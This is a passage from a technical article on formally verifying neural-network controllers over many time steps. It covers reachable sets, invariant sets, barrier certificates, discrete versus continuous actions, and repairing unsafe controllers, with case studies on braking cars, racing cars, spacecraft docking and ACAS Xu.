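2. Compute a set Uₖ that contains every action the controller can return for a state in Xₖ. Any sound single-decision method will do, exact or approximate.
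3. Push Xₖ and Uₖ through the physics to get Xₖ₊₁, a set that contains every possible next state. If wind or sensor noise can disturb the motion, this set has to allow for every disturbance within stated limits.
4. Test whether Xₖ₊₁ overlaps the danger zone. If it doesn't, return to step 1 with Xₖ₊₁.

If no set overlaps the danger zone, the vehicle stays out of it for as many steps as the loop has run. An overlap may be a false alarm unless all the sets are exact.

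Vehicles also move between decisions, so an analysis that checks only the decision times could miss a brief pass through the danger zone. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 1.7 metres between decisions if its controller decides 15 times a second. When differential equations describe the physics, a verifier can instead compute a flowpipe, which is a chain of sets that together contain the state at every instant. The verifier divides the time between two decisions into shorter steps and holds the action constant throughout.

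### From a finite horizon to all time

A proof over k steps covers only those steps. That is enough for a landing, because every flight ends and k can be set higher than the number of steps in the longest possible flight. This takes many steps, about 600 for a ten-second descent. There is no natural end when a satellite has to hold its position for years, so no choice of k is sure to cover its whole operation.

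An invariant set can extend the proof to all time. If the vehicle starts in such a set of states, it is still there after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. If the set contains all the starting states and does not overlap the danger zone, the vehicle is always safe.

Consider a vehicle with a single state variable x, where

x′ = x + u and u = −0.5x

The action cancels half of x, so x′ = 0.5x. Each step therefore maps [−1, 1] onto [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside the original interval. Checking one step is enough to prove that x never leaves [−1, 1].

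More generally, the loop can stop as soon as a new set Xₖ fits inside an earlier one, Xⱼ, because from then on the vehicle can only move among sets that the verifier has already checked. This reasoning works only if the controller and the physics stay the same from step to step, so a rocket that gets lighter as it burns fuel would need its mass as a state variable.

### Losing the link between state and action

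Now suppose that a verifier stores only an interval for x and an interval for u. At the first step, x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5. Both intervals are exact, but they no longer show that u is −0.5 when x is 1. The verifier therefore has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, and it computes that x′ may be as high as 1.5. The interval grows by half at every step when it should shrink by half:

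| Step | Largest possible x, link kept | Largest possible x, link lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 |

After five steps, the bound is 243 times too large. It also cannot be used to prove that [−1, 1] is invariant, because [−1.5, 1.5] does not fit inside [−1, 1]. A steering correction opposes the state, but a method that treats the two as independent counts the correction as a disturbance. Tighter bounds on the network alone would not help, because the bounds on u were already exact.

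The same thing can happen between two state variables. In an oscillating system, the set of possible positions and velocities moves much as if it were rotating. Suppose the set starts as an upright square and turns by 45 degrees at each step. If the verifier rotates its previous box each time and draws a new upright box around the result, the box grows by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps the real square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide.

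### Set descriptions that keep the link

The remedy is to write state and action in terms of the same variables, as a star set does by construction. If x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, then u = −0.5α and x + u = 0.5α.

A trained controller is rarely linear over the whole set, but a verifier can enclose its output between two parallel lines, for example u = −0.5x ± δ. The largest possible |x|, called r here, then follows the rule

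r′ = 0.5r + δ

With δ = 0.1, r falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, and settles at 0.2. The slack δ is added at every step, but the controller's correction keeps it from building up.

Taylor models extend this idea to curved functions. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, the sine of a rocket's tilt θ determines how much of its engine's thrust pushes sideways. If θ is between −20 and 20 degrees, a plain interval bounds sin θ between −0.342 and 0.342. With θ in radians, a Taylor model gives θ ± 0.0071, which is far tighter for any particular tilt and preserves the dependence on θ.

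Flow* is the best-known tool for building flowpipes from Taylor models, and tools such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach add bounds for the neural network. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reports that earlier combinations of Taylor models and network bounds typically convert the Taylor model to plain intervals before bounding the network, which loses the link between the state and the network's output. The paper's own tool, DiffReach, uses a version of CROWN in which the upper and lower lines have the same slope. The network's output is then also a Taylor model, which the tool can pass directly to the physics.

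Polynomial zonotopes, which the tool CORA supports, allow products and powers of the variables that multiply an ordinary zonotope's vectors. Suppose one step adds x² and a later step subtracts it. An ordinary zonotope has to replace each square with a new variable between 0 and 1, so the computed difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope stores both terms as the same square, so they cancel.

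Symbolic analysis keeps the link across several time steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with concrete analysis, which draws a box around the states after every step. A symbolic method writes two or more steps as one mixed-integer program, with a copy of the controller and the physics for each step, and draws a box only at the end. Each copy makes the program harder to solve, so the paper's forward analysis handles at most ten steps at a time.

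### Two learned controllers followed step by step

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, applied star sets to an emergency brake. They trained the controller with DDPG in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network has two inputs, the distance d to a stationary obstacle and the speed v, and hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. For the proof, they replaced the simulator with a simple model that behaved much like it in test runs:

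d′ = d − v/15

v′ = v + a/15

The controller commands a braking force, but the model uses an acceleration a, so a second small network converts one to the other. Its inputs are the braking command and the speed, which depend on each other. Polyhedra and plain intervals lost this dependence, and after two time steps their bounds were too loose to be useful.

Star sets kept the link between state and action. The exact version split into more and more sets and took 831 seconds for 50 steps. A faster version, which draws a single box around all the sets after each step, took 104 seconds. In this case the boxes added almost no error over the first 45 steps and very little over the last five, because the method still kept state and action together within each step.

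The proof covers 60 steps, or four seconds, for cars that start 97 to 97.5 metres away at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. In Tran and colleagues' example run, which has a similar start, the car takes 128 steps to stop, so the proof covers less than half of a run like that. The property they chose partly makes up for this, because it requires the car to have enough time left for an emergency stop at every step, not just to have avoided a crash so far. Full braking at the end of the 60 steps would therefore still prevent a collision, but nobody has proved that the controller will brake hard enough.

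Tran and colleagues also raised the starting speed until the proof failed. From 90 to 100 metres away, they could prove safety up to 26 metres per second. From 50 to 60 metres the limit was 15, and from 10 to 20 metres it was 4. They estimate that a car braking fully needs v²/25 metres to stop, so it could stop within 10 metres from almost 16 metres per second. The controller may explain this gap, since all its training runs began about 100 metres from the obstacle. The bounds may also be too loose, and the published limits don't show how much each contributes.

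Two inputs are very few, and in *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) looked for the point at which closed-loop verification fails as inputs are added. Their small autonomous racing car drives through hallways with right-angled turns. It steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest wall along each of up to 1,081 laser rays. The verifier, Verisig, treats the network as part of the physical system and uses Flow* to follow the combined system.

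Near a corner, slight uncertainty about the car's position or heading means that a ray might hit either of two walls. The formula for the measured distance differs between the walls, so the verifier has to follow both cases for each such ray, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

The team trained controllers with DDPG and with TD3, a more stable successor that uses two critics.

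| Training | Units in each of two hidden layers | Rays | Controllers verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, nearly complete |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 |
| TD3 | 64 or 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 |

Most of the failures in the table are runs that exceeded the time limit, and one is a software crash, so they don't show that those controllers are unsafe. Verifying the controller with 41 rays was barely feasible. Ivanov and colleagues divided its starting positions into 100 pieces, each 0.2 centimetres wide. Each piece took more than three hours on average, and two hadn't finished after 24 hours. Running the 100 pieces one after another would take about two weeks.

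With 21 rays, five of six controllers trained with TD3 passed, compared with two of six trained with DDPG. The samples are small, but they suggest the training method can matter as much for verification as the size of the network. The reward penalised sharp steering, partly because smoother controllers are easier to verify.

The team then used the verified controllers to drive the real car. About 90 per cent of the runs were safe when the team covered all reflective surfaces in the hallway. The car crashed more often in the unmodified hallway because reflections gave the LiDAR wrong distances. The proofs assumed a LiDAR without such faults. Simulations with similar faults reproduced the crashes.

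### Certificates instead of reachable sets

In another benchmark, a 12-kilogram spacecraft has to dock with a second one. The simulation is two-dimensional, with four state variables (position and velocity along each axis) and thrusters that push with up to 1 newton along each axis. The craft must get within 0.35 metres of its target along both axes. It must also obey a speed limit that falls from about 0.22 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres to 0.2 at the target. The proof therefore has to show both that the craft always arrives and that it never exceeds the speed limit.

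*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes three reachability methods that failed on this task. Working forwards from the starting states, the team couldn't find a sequence of sets that ended entirely inside the docking zone. Working backwards from the docking zone, they struggled to compute large enough sets of earlier states.

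The third method divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another wherever at least one state in the first could reach the second. If every chain of arrows led to the docking zone, the craft would always arrive. But a chain can enter a cell at one state and leave it from another, so it may describe a route that no spacecraft could fly. In one such chain, the craft approaches the target for three cells, then its velocity changes sign and it drifts away. Even with smaller cells, every cell still had a chain that left the region under study.

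The group had partial success with k-induction, which proves that something holds after k steps from any state in a region, wherever the flight began. They proved that within 12 steps, either the craft's distance from the target or its speed decreases. Both are measured as sums of absolute values along the two axes, which suits a verifier for piecewise linear functions. Speed can't keep decreasing forever, so the craft must at some point move closer. The proof covers positions up to 25 metres away along each axis and required 71 separate regions. But it doesn't rule out the craft turning away later, so it doesn't show that the craft docks.

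Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, obtained a full proof by a different route. A certificate of this kind is a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions, with constants α > β and ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- Wherever V(x) ≤ β and x is not yet in the goal, V decreases by at least ε in the next step.

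The vehicle starts with V at or below β, and V can only decrease from there, so the vehicle never reaches an unsafe state. V can't decrease forever, so the vehicle eventually reaches the goal. Until then, the states with V ≤ β act as an invariant set.

For the example x′ = 0.5x, V = |x| is such a certificate. Let the starting states be |x| ≤ 1, the unsafe states |x| ≥ 2 and the goal |x| ≤ 0.1, with β = 1 and α = 2. Outside the goal, V falls by 0.5|x| at each step, which is more than 0.05, so ε = 0.05 works. The certificate proves that x reaches the goal within 18 steps, although it actually takes at most four.

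Each condition involves at most one step ahead, so the verifier needs only one copy of the controller, one of the physics and two of V, even though the proof covers flights of any length. Following the spacecraft directly to its target would take dozens of copies of the controller, because docking took 50 steps or more on average in simulation.

Finding V is the hard part. Mandal and colleagues train a small neural network to serve as V, together with the controller, and then use Marabou to search for states that violate a condition. They add any such states, along with others nearby, to the training data and train again. The certificate is complete when Marabou finds no more violations. The proof therefore applies to the retrained controller, which may behave differently from the original.

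In its basic form, this method succeeded in only one run, for starts within 1 metre along each axis. It worked up to 3 metres once they fixed V by hand in the goal and unsafe states, which left the network less to learn. To cover more distant starts, they chained several controllers. The first brings the craft to the target from close by, and each later one brings it from further out into the region the previous one covers. With five controllers, they proved safe docking from up to 11 metres along each axis, after a little over nine hours of computation.

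This is a complete answer to the question, including arrival, but the problem is still small. In the original benchmark, the craft may start up to 150 metres away. Each controller has only 40 hidden units, and the physics in this simplified model is linear. The certificate also barely limits how long docking may take, because with ε = 10⁻⁷, V may need ten million steps to fall by 1.

### Working backwards from the danger zone

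Backward analysis failed on the docking task, but it can help when it covers only the last few steps. Akinwande and colleagues run forward analysis from the starting states for most of the horizon, and backward analysis from the danger zone or goal for the rest. To prove that a vehicle avoids danger, they overestimate the set of states from which it might reach the danger zone, then show that the forward sets don't overlap this set or the zone itself. To prove that it reaches a goal, they underestimate the set of states from which it is certain to arrive, then show that the last forward set lies inside this set.

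Suppose each step halves the state, so x′ = 0.5x, and the system starts in [−1, 1] with the goal [−0.1, 0.1]. Working backward from the goal, the states that reach it in two steps are [−0.4, 0.4]. Working forward, two steps take the starting interval to [−0.25, 0.25]. Since [−0.25, 0.25] lies inside [−0.4, 0.4], every starting state reaches the goal in four steps.

They tested the combination on three benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion, which has a category for neural-network control. The benchmarks are a cart, a simplified car with four state variables and a rigid aircraft with six. The table gives times in seconds for the medium-sized controllers.

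| Benchmark | Steps | Forward only, both properties | Combined, avoids danger | Combined, reaches goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 20 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Car | 50 | 1,158 | 260 | 261 |
| Aircraft | 10 | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 |

Forward analysis settles both properties in one run, while the combined method needs a run for each. With both runs counted, the combined method is 2.2 times as fast as forward analysis for the car, but slower for the cart and the aircraft. If only danger avoidance is checked, it is also faster for the aircraft. For the car, it replaced only the last three of 50 forward steps, so those three probably take much of the forward analysis's time.

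The controllers in these tests learned by imitating a model-predictive controller, so the results provide little evidence about networks trained by reinforcement learning. Computing time is also a concern, since forward analysis alone took more than an hour and a half to cover ten time steps in the aircraft test.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also works backwards, but it computes a value for every state, usually on a grid, instead of pushing sets through the physics. The value is the closest the vehicle will come to the danger zone under the worst possible disturbances, and the vehicle may fail from any state whose value is zero or less. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adapts the method to controllers that receive an inaccurate estimate of the state, such as one that steers a taxiing aircraft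 using a position estimated from camera images. It treats the estimation error as another disturbance and, if the controller is a neural network, uses a network verifier to bound its possible outputs.

The method can avoid much of the overestimation that builds up when a verifier propagates sets of states forward step by step. But its grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the taxiing aircraft's three variables need a million points, and nine variables would need 10¹⁸.

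### More dimensions and longer flights

Graphics processors have made it possible to analyse much larger systems. DiffReach took 0.2 seconds on a single graphics processor to compute reachable sets for six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as those Shen and Chou estimated from 100,000 simulated flights. Since samples can miss extreme states, the true ratio may be smaller.

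Long horizons remain difficult even with the link preserved. When Shen and Chou followed a single quadrotor under a neural controller for up to five times their usual horizon, the bounds grew without limit in 42 per cent of the trials. Splitting the starting ranges of the critical state variables reduced this to 24 per cent. In the trials with finite bounds, the median volume at the longest horizon was 18.6 times the sampled volume without splitting and 6.2 times with it. Shen and Chou also trained controllers with a penalty on the size of the reachable sets, which made the sets much tighter with only a slight loss of performance.

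### What a closed-loop proof of the landing would need

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues follow the rocket through a descent. Doing so would first require equations for the physics, because a reachability tool can't propagate a set of states through Box2D, the simulator's physics engine, as it can through a formula. For the flight before touchdown, an engineer could write the equations of a rigid body with three thrust forces. These contain products such as engine power times the sine of an angle, which Taylor models can handle. The proof would then apply only to the equations, so someone would also have to show that they match the simulator, as Tran and colleagues did for the brake.

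Touchdown is harder to analyze because the rocket may land on one leg or the other, bounce or slide, and each contact changes its velocity abruptly. The analysis would have to follow these cases separately, much as Verisig has to follow a ray that might hit either wall. A simpler option is to end the analysis just above the deck and prove that the rocket arrives there upright, slowly and over the barge, though this would not verify the touchdown itself.

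The analysis would also need either a model of the barge's motion or a limit on how far the barge can move in one step.

The network is also harder to analyze than in the single-decision check. The physics depends on the strength of the commands as well as their signs, so a closed-loop analysis has to include the final tanh functions and can no longer rely on exact polytopes. The previous commands are also inputs to the network, so the verifier has to track how each action depends on both the previous action and the state.

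The analysis must also cover many starting states. Position, velocity, tilt and angular velocity make six variables, and dividing the range of each into ten pieces gives a million boxes. At an hour per box, one processor would need 114 years. The boxes are independent, so many processors could share the work, and a narrow set of starting states would need far fewer boxes.

Controllers that choose from a short list of actions avoid some of these difficulties, because a verifier can follow each action separately. For the rocket, a first proof might cover one second of flight from a narrow range of states well above the barge. If the controller decides once per frame, the proof would cover 60 steps, as many as in the braking study.

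## Why continuous actions are harder to verify than class labels

An image classifier returns one label from a fixed list, and an ACAS Xu network returns one of five advisories. The rocket controller returns three numbers, each from a continuous range. Most of the reasons to expect the rocket controller to be harder to verify have little to do with the type of output. For example, a controller that picks from a list may also have no known right answer, and its rules may cover a wide region of states. Continuous actions make the clearest difference when a verifier follows the vehicle over many steps.

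### No known right answer

To check a classifier, an engineer usually starts from an image whose correct label is known. If the network gives label i the score zᵢ and the correct label is c, the property is

z_c − zᵢ > 0 for every other label i

throughout a small region around the image. Everett treats this as one minimisation for each wrong label, so a classifier with ten labels needs nine. The engineer only has to choose the size of the region.

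When a rocket leans 10 degrees to the right, many engine angles could work, depending on the side thrust, the speed and what the controller does next. There is no single correct angle to check the controller's choice against, so someone has to define which actions are unacceptable, as Yang and colleagues did with their two rules.

Reinforcement-learning controllers have no correct label for each state because of how they learn, whether they return a continuous action or pick from a list. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, point out that deep reinforcement learning has no predefined correct action for a given state. Two of their three test controllers pick from a list. Pensieve picks one of six bitrates for a video stream, and CMARS assigns blocks of radio capacity to groups of mobile users.

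Labels don't remove the need for rules either. The 45 networks in HorizontalCAS, a benchmark from the ACAS Xu family, were trained to reproduce a table of advisories, so their accuracy can be measured, and it is over 94 per cent. Yang and colleagues still had to write three safety properties for them, and two of these seem to be the wrong way round. They cover an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead, and require that "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing, not have the lowest output. The original ACAS Xu networks select the advisory with the lowest output, so for them this rule would rule out doing nothing. But Yang and colleagues state that HorizontalCAS selects the highest output, so their rule, read literally, only requires that doing nothing not be rated the worst option. This may be a mistake in the paper rather than the code, but a verifier could not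 detect it in either.

One way to manage without a right answer is to compare the controller with itself. Zangooei and colleagues check properties of the form

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

for every state x in a range and every permitted small change s, where π is the controller. If f is the absolute difference between the two actions, the property limits how strongly the controller reacts to noise. If f is the signed difference, it can express a rule such as "a better connection must not lead to a much lower bitrate". As with the rocket's rules, a controller that ignores its inputs can pass, so Zangooei and colleagues present the tests as a safety check for controllers that already perform well.

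### Small neighbourhoods and wide regions

Bacci and Parker write in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* that verification of image classifiers mostly looks for attacks close to inputs whose correct output is known. The rocket's property 1 covers a much larger region of inputs, because it lets five of the nine inputs vary over the whole range visited in training.

Wide input regions are harder to verify because more neurons cross zero. Zangooei and colleagues measured the effect on Pensieve by checking the middle 60 per cent of each input's range, then larger shares up to the full range, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. They settled most queries at 60 and 80 per cent, but many more timed out at 100. The region's volume grows much faster than these percentages because 19 of the 25 inputs vary together. The other six record which bitrates are available and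 stay fixed. Checking 60 per cent of each range covers only 0.006 per cent of the full volume, and checking 80 per cent covers 1.4 per cent.

Pensieve has discrete actions, so continuous actions did not cause this difficulty. Network size also affected how many queries ended without an answer. A version with 27,142 parameters had about 45 per cent fewer such queries than one with 103,174, and earned almost the same reward.

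### A single decision

For one decision, the rocket's rules are no harder to express than a rule about labels. Property 1 comes down to two constraints on the raw outputs, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₃ ≥ 0, and each HorizontalCAS property forbids outputs with

y₁ ≤ y₂, y₁ ≤ y₃, y₁ ≤ y₄ and y₁ ≤ y₅

where y₁ belongs to "clear of conflict". Both are short lists of linear constraints, and the same program can check either. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe single-decision checks in this general way. The network's outputs may be action values, probabilities or control commands, and an engineer can write the query in VNN-LIB, a common specification language for neural-network verifiers.

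Discrete actions can require more queries than continuous ones when a property compares two decisions. The highest-scoring action in each decision isn't known in advance, so Zangooei and colleagues check every forbidden pair of actions separately. For Pensieve, a rule against dropping the bitrate by three or more levels produces six pairs, and a rule against jumps that large in either direction produces 12. For CMARS with 30 actions, a rule against jumps of 16 or more produces 210. Their third controller, Aurora, adjusts the sending rate of an internet connection by a continuous amount, so the verifier can compare the two outputs directly.

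The same would happen with a discrete version of the rocket controller. If each of the three controls had a negative, a neutral and a positive setting (or low, medium and high for engine power), there would be 27 actions. Property 1 would forbid the 12 in which neither steering control pushes left. For each of these, the verifier would have to compare the action's score with the other 26 to find out whether it can be the highest. The continuous version has one forbidden set with two constraints. Exact analysis does most of its cutting in the hidden layers, which could be the same in both versions.

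### What the running times show

Yang and colleagues' measurements seem to contradict this, because the rocket controllers took much longer to analyse than the HorizontalCAS networks. The table covers the 11 HorizontalCAS networks that broke a property and 15 repairs of the three rocket controllers. In each round of a repair, the program analyses the current network and retrains it if necessary. The time per round is the reachability time divided by the number of rounds.

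| | HorizontalCAS | Rocket lander |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 scores | 3 continuous commands |
| ReLU units | 300 | 100 |
| Inputs | 5 | 9 |
| Rounds per repair | 2 to 14 | 2 to 6 |
| Reachability time per repair | 3.1 to 61.6 s | 122.9 to 997.0 s |
| Median time per round | 1.8 s | 143 s |
| Peak memory | 4.9 to 5.0 GB | 13.4 to 16.7 GB |

The rocket controllers have a third as many ReLU units, yet a typical round takes about 80 times as long. The number of rounds explains little of this, since the median is three for both. For one rocket repair, the reported reachability time (700.5 seconds) is longer than the time for the whole repair (446.1 seconds), so the two figures probably come from separate runs. An error of this size would not change the overall comparison.

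The comparison still doesn't show that continuous actions cause the delay, because too many other things differ. The rocket's input box has 16 times as many corners for the exact method to store. The regions also differ greatly in size. One HorizontalCAS property covers about one part in 80 million of the networks' input space, another fixes the intruder's heading at a single value, and the widest covers 0.07 per cent. Even among the three rocket controllers, which share an architecture but not their weights, the median time per round ranged from 69 to 215 seconds.

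A fair test would change only the output layer and keep the inputs, region and hidden layers the same, as in the example with 27 actions. Two separate benchmarks cannot be compared this way.

### How far an action moves when a sensor is wrong

Small errors can leave a class label unchanged. If the two highest scores are 0.7 and 0.2 and sensor noise changes each score by at most 0.1, the classifier still picks the same label. A continuous action almost always changes a little under noise, so it makes no sense to require the same output. The engineer has to decide how much change is acceptable.

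A limit on how fast the network's output can change gives a simple guarantee:

‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

The number K is called a Lipschitz constant. If K = 5 and the sensor error is at most 0.01, the action changes by at most 0.05. Every ReLU network has such a constant, but a controller that chooses the highest-scoring action from a list does not, because its action jumps at the boundary between two choices. Zangooei and colleagues found a state in which changing CMARS's inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its allocation from 3 units to 29.

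Continuous actions have an advantage here, but only if K is small. In another CMARS state, changing each input by at most 0.01 lowered the score of the chosen action from 0.705 to −0.018, so the score changed at least 72 times as much as any input. If a controller used such a steep output directly as a throttle setting, small amounts of noise would also cause large throttle changes.

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that a single limit on K cannot suit every part of the input space and may keep a controller from reaching the best solution. A rocket, for example, may need gentle steering high above the barge and a quick response near the deck. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) nevertheless uses a global limit for controllers that learn by imitating an expert. This limit gives a bound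 on how much reward the controller can lose under the worst permitted disturbance of its inputs.

For controllers that choose their actions at random, the two types of output behave much more alike. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. For a continuous action drawn from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, and for an action drawn from a list, the bounds are

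TV ≤ ‖change in the mean‖ / (σ√(2π))

TV ≤ ‖change in the scores‖ / 4

The first formula assumes that σ is the same for every component of the action. If σ = 0.5 and the mean moves by 0.1, no event's probability changes by more than about 8 per cent. If the scores change by 0.1 instead, the limit is 2.5 per cent. Both bounds grow in proportion to the change in the network's raw outputs. But the rocket controller adds no randomness after training, and the Gaussian bound becomes useless as σ shrinks. At σ = 0.04, the same shift in the mean gives a bound of almost 100 per cent, even though the actions have barely moved. The distance between actions is a better measure for such a controller.

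Methods built for discrete actions don't always work for continuous ones. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains for certified robustness in deep Q-learning agents, which choose the action with the highest estimated value. It relies on policy smoothing, which adds random noise to every observation and limits the total disturbance over an episode instead of the disturbance at each step.

Certified training, which trains a network to be easier to verify, also needs changes for continuous actions. For classifiers, it usually penalises the worst scores that the verifier's bounds allow, which requires knowing the correct label. *BernBRS* (2026) adapts the method to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 inputs and six continuous commands. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, supplies no labels, so the training program places a small box around each observation,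 computes how widely each command could vary within it, and penalises that width. A controller could reduce this penalty by ignoring its sensors, so we also need to check its return. The trained controller's return averaged 4,339 over ten episodes.

A verifier can also enclose the actions of a controller that works from camera images. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) uses zonotopes to enclose six continuous commands of a robot with a gripper. The enclosure starts from 32 numbers inside the network, not from the pixels, and lets each number change by up to 0.24. In 180 evaluations, random sampling and a targeted search found no action outside the enclosure. The study uses test runs to assess statistically whether the 32 numbers stay within this range when the camera position changes.

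Most of these guarantees limit the error in a single action, but Marzari and colleagues warn that small errors can add up to a failure over a long run.

### How a finite list helps over many steps

Consider a controller with only two actions:

x′ = x + u, where u = −0.5 if x > 0 and u = 0.5 otherwise

Suppose x starts anywhere between −1 and 1. A verifier that loses the link between state and action gets [−1.5, 1.5], as in the earlier example with a continuous action. If it splits the interval at zero, each part has one known action. States above zero move down by 0.5 and the others move up by 0.5, so together they fill exactly [−0.5, 0.5]. Since this lies inside the starting interval, x never leaves [−1, 1].

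Cutting helps less when the action is continuous. In that earlier example, u = −0.5x and the exact result is also [−0.5, 0.5]. After a cut at zero, the upper part has x between 0 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0. If the verifier stores these as separate intervals, it has to allow for x = 1 with u = 0, so the two parts together give [−1, 1]. Twenty parts of width 0.1 give [−0.55, 0.55]. More cuts reduce the error but never remove it, unless the verifier tracks how the action depends on the state.

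Splitting by action can multiply the number of pieces at every step. In the two-action example, both pieces cross zero after the first step, so the verifier must split each one again. Here it can merge them without any loss because they overlap almost completely. In general, merging adds states that the vehicle cannot reach. If the verifier keeps the pieces separate, five actions can produce 5ᵏ action sequences after k steps, which is almost ten million after ten steps.

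A trained network also rarely switches between actions along a boundary as simple as x = 0. Bacci and Parker use branch and bound to divide boxes of states into parts with one known action each. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) divide the state space into cells and use a verifier to list the possible actions in each cell. They follow each action separately and mark every cell the vehicle could enter next.

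One test of this method used a car that has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out. The car has three possible actions, and the final grid had 341,523 cells. The verifier ReluVal found 344,127 combinations of cell and action in 73 seconds, so fewer than 1 per cent of the cells allowed more than one action. Reluplex needed almost 16 hours for the same job. Testing 100 random samples per cell took 173 seconds and missed one action.

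When a discrete controller has only one possible action in a cell, it adds no uncertainty there. For continuous outputs, Julian and Kochenderfer would store a polytope of possible actions for each cell, which has some width wherever the controller's output varies within the cell. That width shrinks as the cell gets smaller, whereas a cell on the boundary between two discrete actions allows both however small it is.

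### Why five advisories are still hard

A short list of actions helps make a closed-loop proof feasible, as ACAS Xu shows. Once per second, the system advises the aircraft to fly straight or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. While the turn rate is fixed, linear equations describe the aircraft's position and velocity, so a verifier can accurately compute how each set of possible states moves.

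*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) explains why the rest of the loop is harder to handle. The networks take distances and angles as inputs, and converting positions into these is nonlinear. The system also switches between networks according to the previous advisory, so the verifier can't merge two sets of aircraft positions without recording which advisory led to each. Two aircraft that start at the edge of the system's range, 60,760 feet apart, and fly towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each, meet after about 25 seconds. At one advisory per second, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences of advisories, although the networks would rule out most of them.

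*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gave the first sound guarantees for the complete loop, but not a full proof of safety. Sheikhi and Bak note that other studies fixed the aircraft's speeds or allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty in position. In 2023 they believed that the full range of starting positions, speeds and headings could not yet be verified. The system is not safe over this full range when the aircraft are at the same altitude. With an intruder that flies straight, eight of their million simulations ended in a collision. A verifier would have to find such cases and prove the rest safe.

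Bak and Tran made the problem easier by changing the controller to round the state to a point on a grid before passing it to the network, so every cell has exactly one advisory. Rounding would also give a continuous controller a single action per cell, so the verifier would no longer have to enclose the network's output. But Sheikhi and Bak caution that the approach may not suit controllers with more inputs. With 20 values for each of the rocket's nine inputs, the grid would have 512 billion cells.

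## Repairing a controller that fails the check

When a rocket controller fails the check, exact analysis lists the states in which it misbehaves. Repair then changes the faulty controller until it satisfies the required properties, while trying to preserve its performance. Training a new controller from scratch may not help, since ordinary training produced the fault.

### Retraining from the unsafe states

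For controllers trained by reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues alternate between exact reachability analysis and DDPG training:

1. Compute the polytopes of states in which the controller breaks a property. If there are none, stop.
2. Take the vertices of the polytopes as representative unsafe states.
3. Run one simulated episode from each of them. Whenever the controller takes a forbidden action, record a penalty as the reward for that step.
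4. Store the new steps in a buffer, and train on random batches that mix them with records from the original training.
5. Return to step 1 with the changed controller.

The penalty is normally the lowest reward in the old records, and for the rocket it is −30. It lowers the critic's target, which reduces the critic's estimate of the forbidden action's value. The actor then shifts towards actions with higher estimates, so nobody has to specify the correct engine angle. The old records keep examples of normal flight in the training data, which should help the controller retain its ability to land.

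A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. In Lunar Lander, a safe landing scores 200 points more than a crash. Ignoring the discount, a forbidden action with a penalty of 30 would still increase the expected reward if it raised the chance of landing safely by more than 15 percentage points. The guarantee comes entirely from step 1, because the loop reports success only when the analysis finds no unsafe states.

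Step 3 needs a simulator that can start in any state, including states no flight would reach. If an episode begins just above the deck at the highest descent speed seen in training, the rocket will probably crash whatever the controller does. Training on such an episode can still make the controller less likely to issue a forbidden command, but it teaches the controller little about landing.

### Moving each output to the nearest safe one

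Collision-avoidance networks learn from a table of advisories, so their repair needs no simulator. For each unsafe output y, Yang and colleagues compute a nearby safe output and train the network towards it:

ŷ = y + (1 + α)Δy

Here Δy is the shortest step from y to the edge of the forbidden set, and α is a small positive number that moves the target just past the edge.

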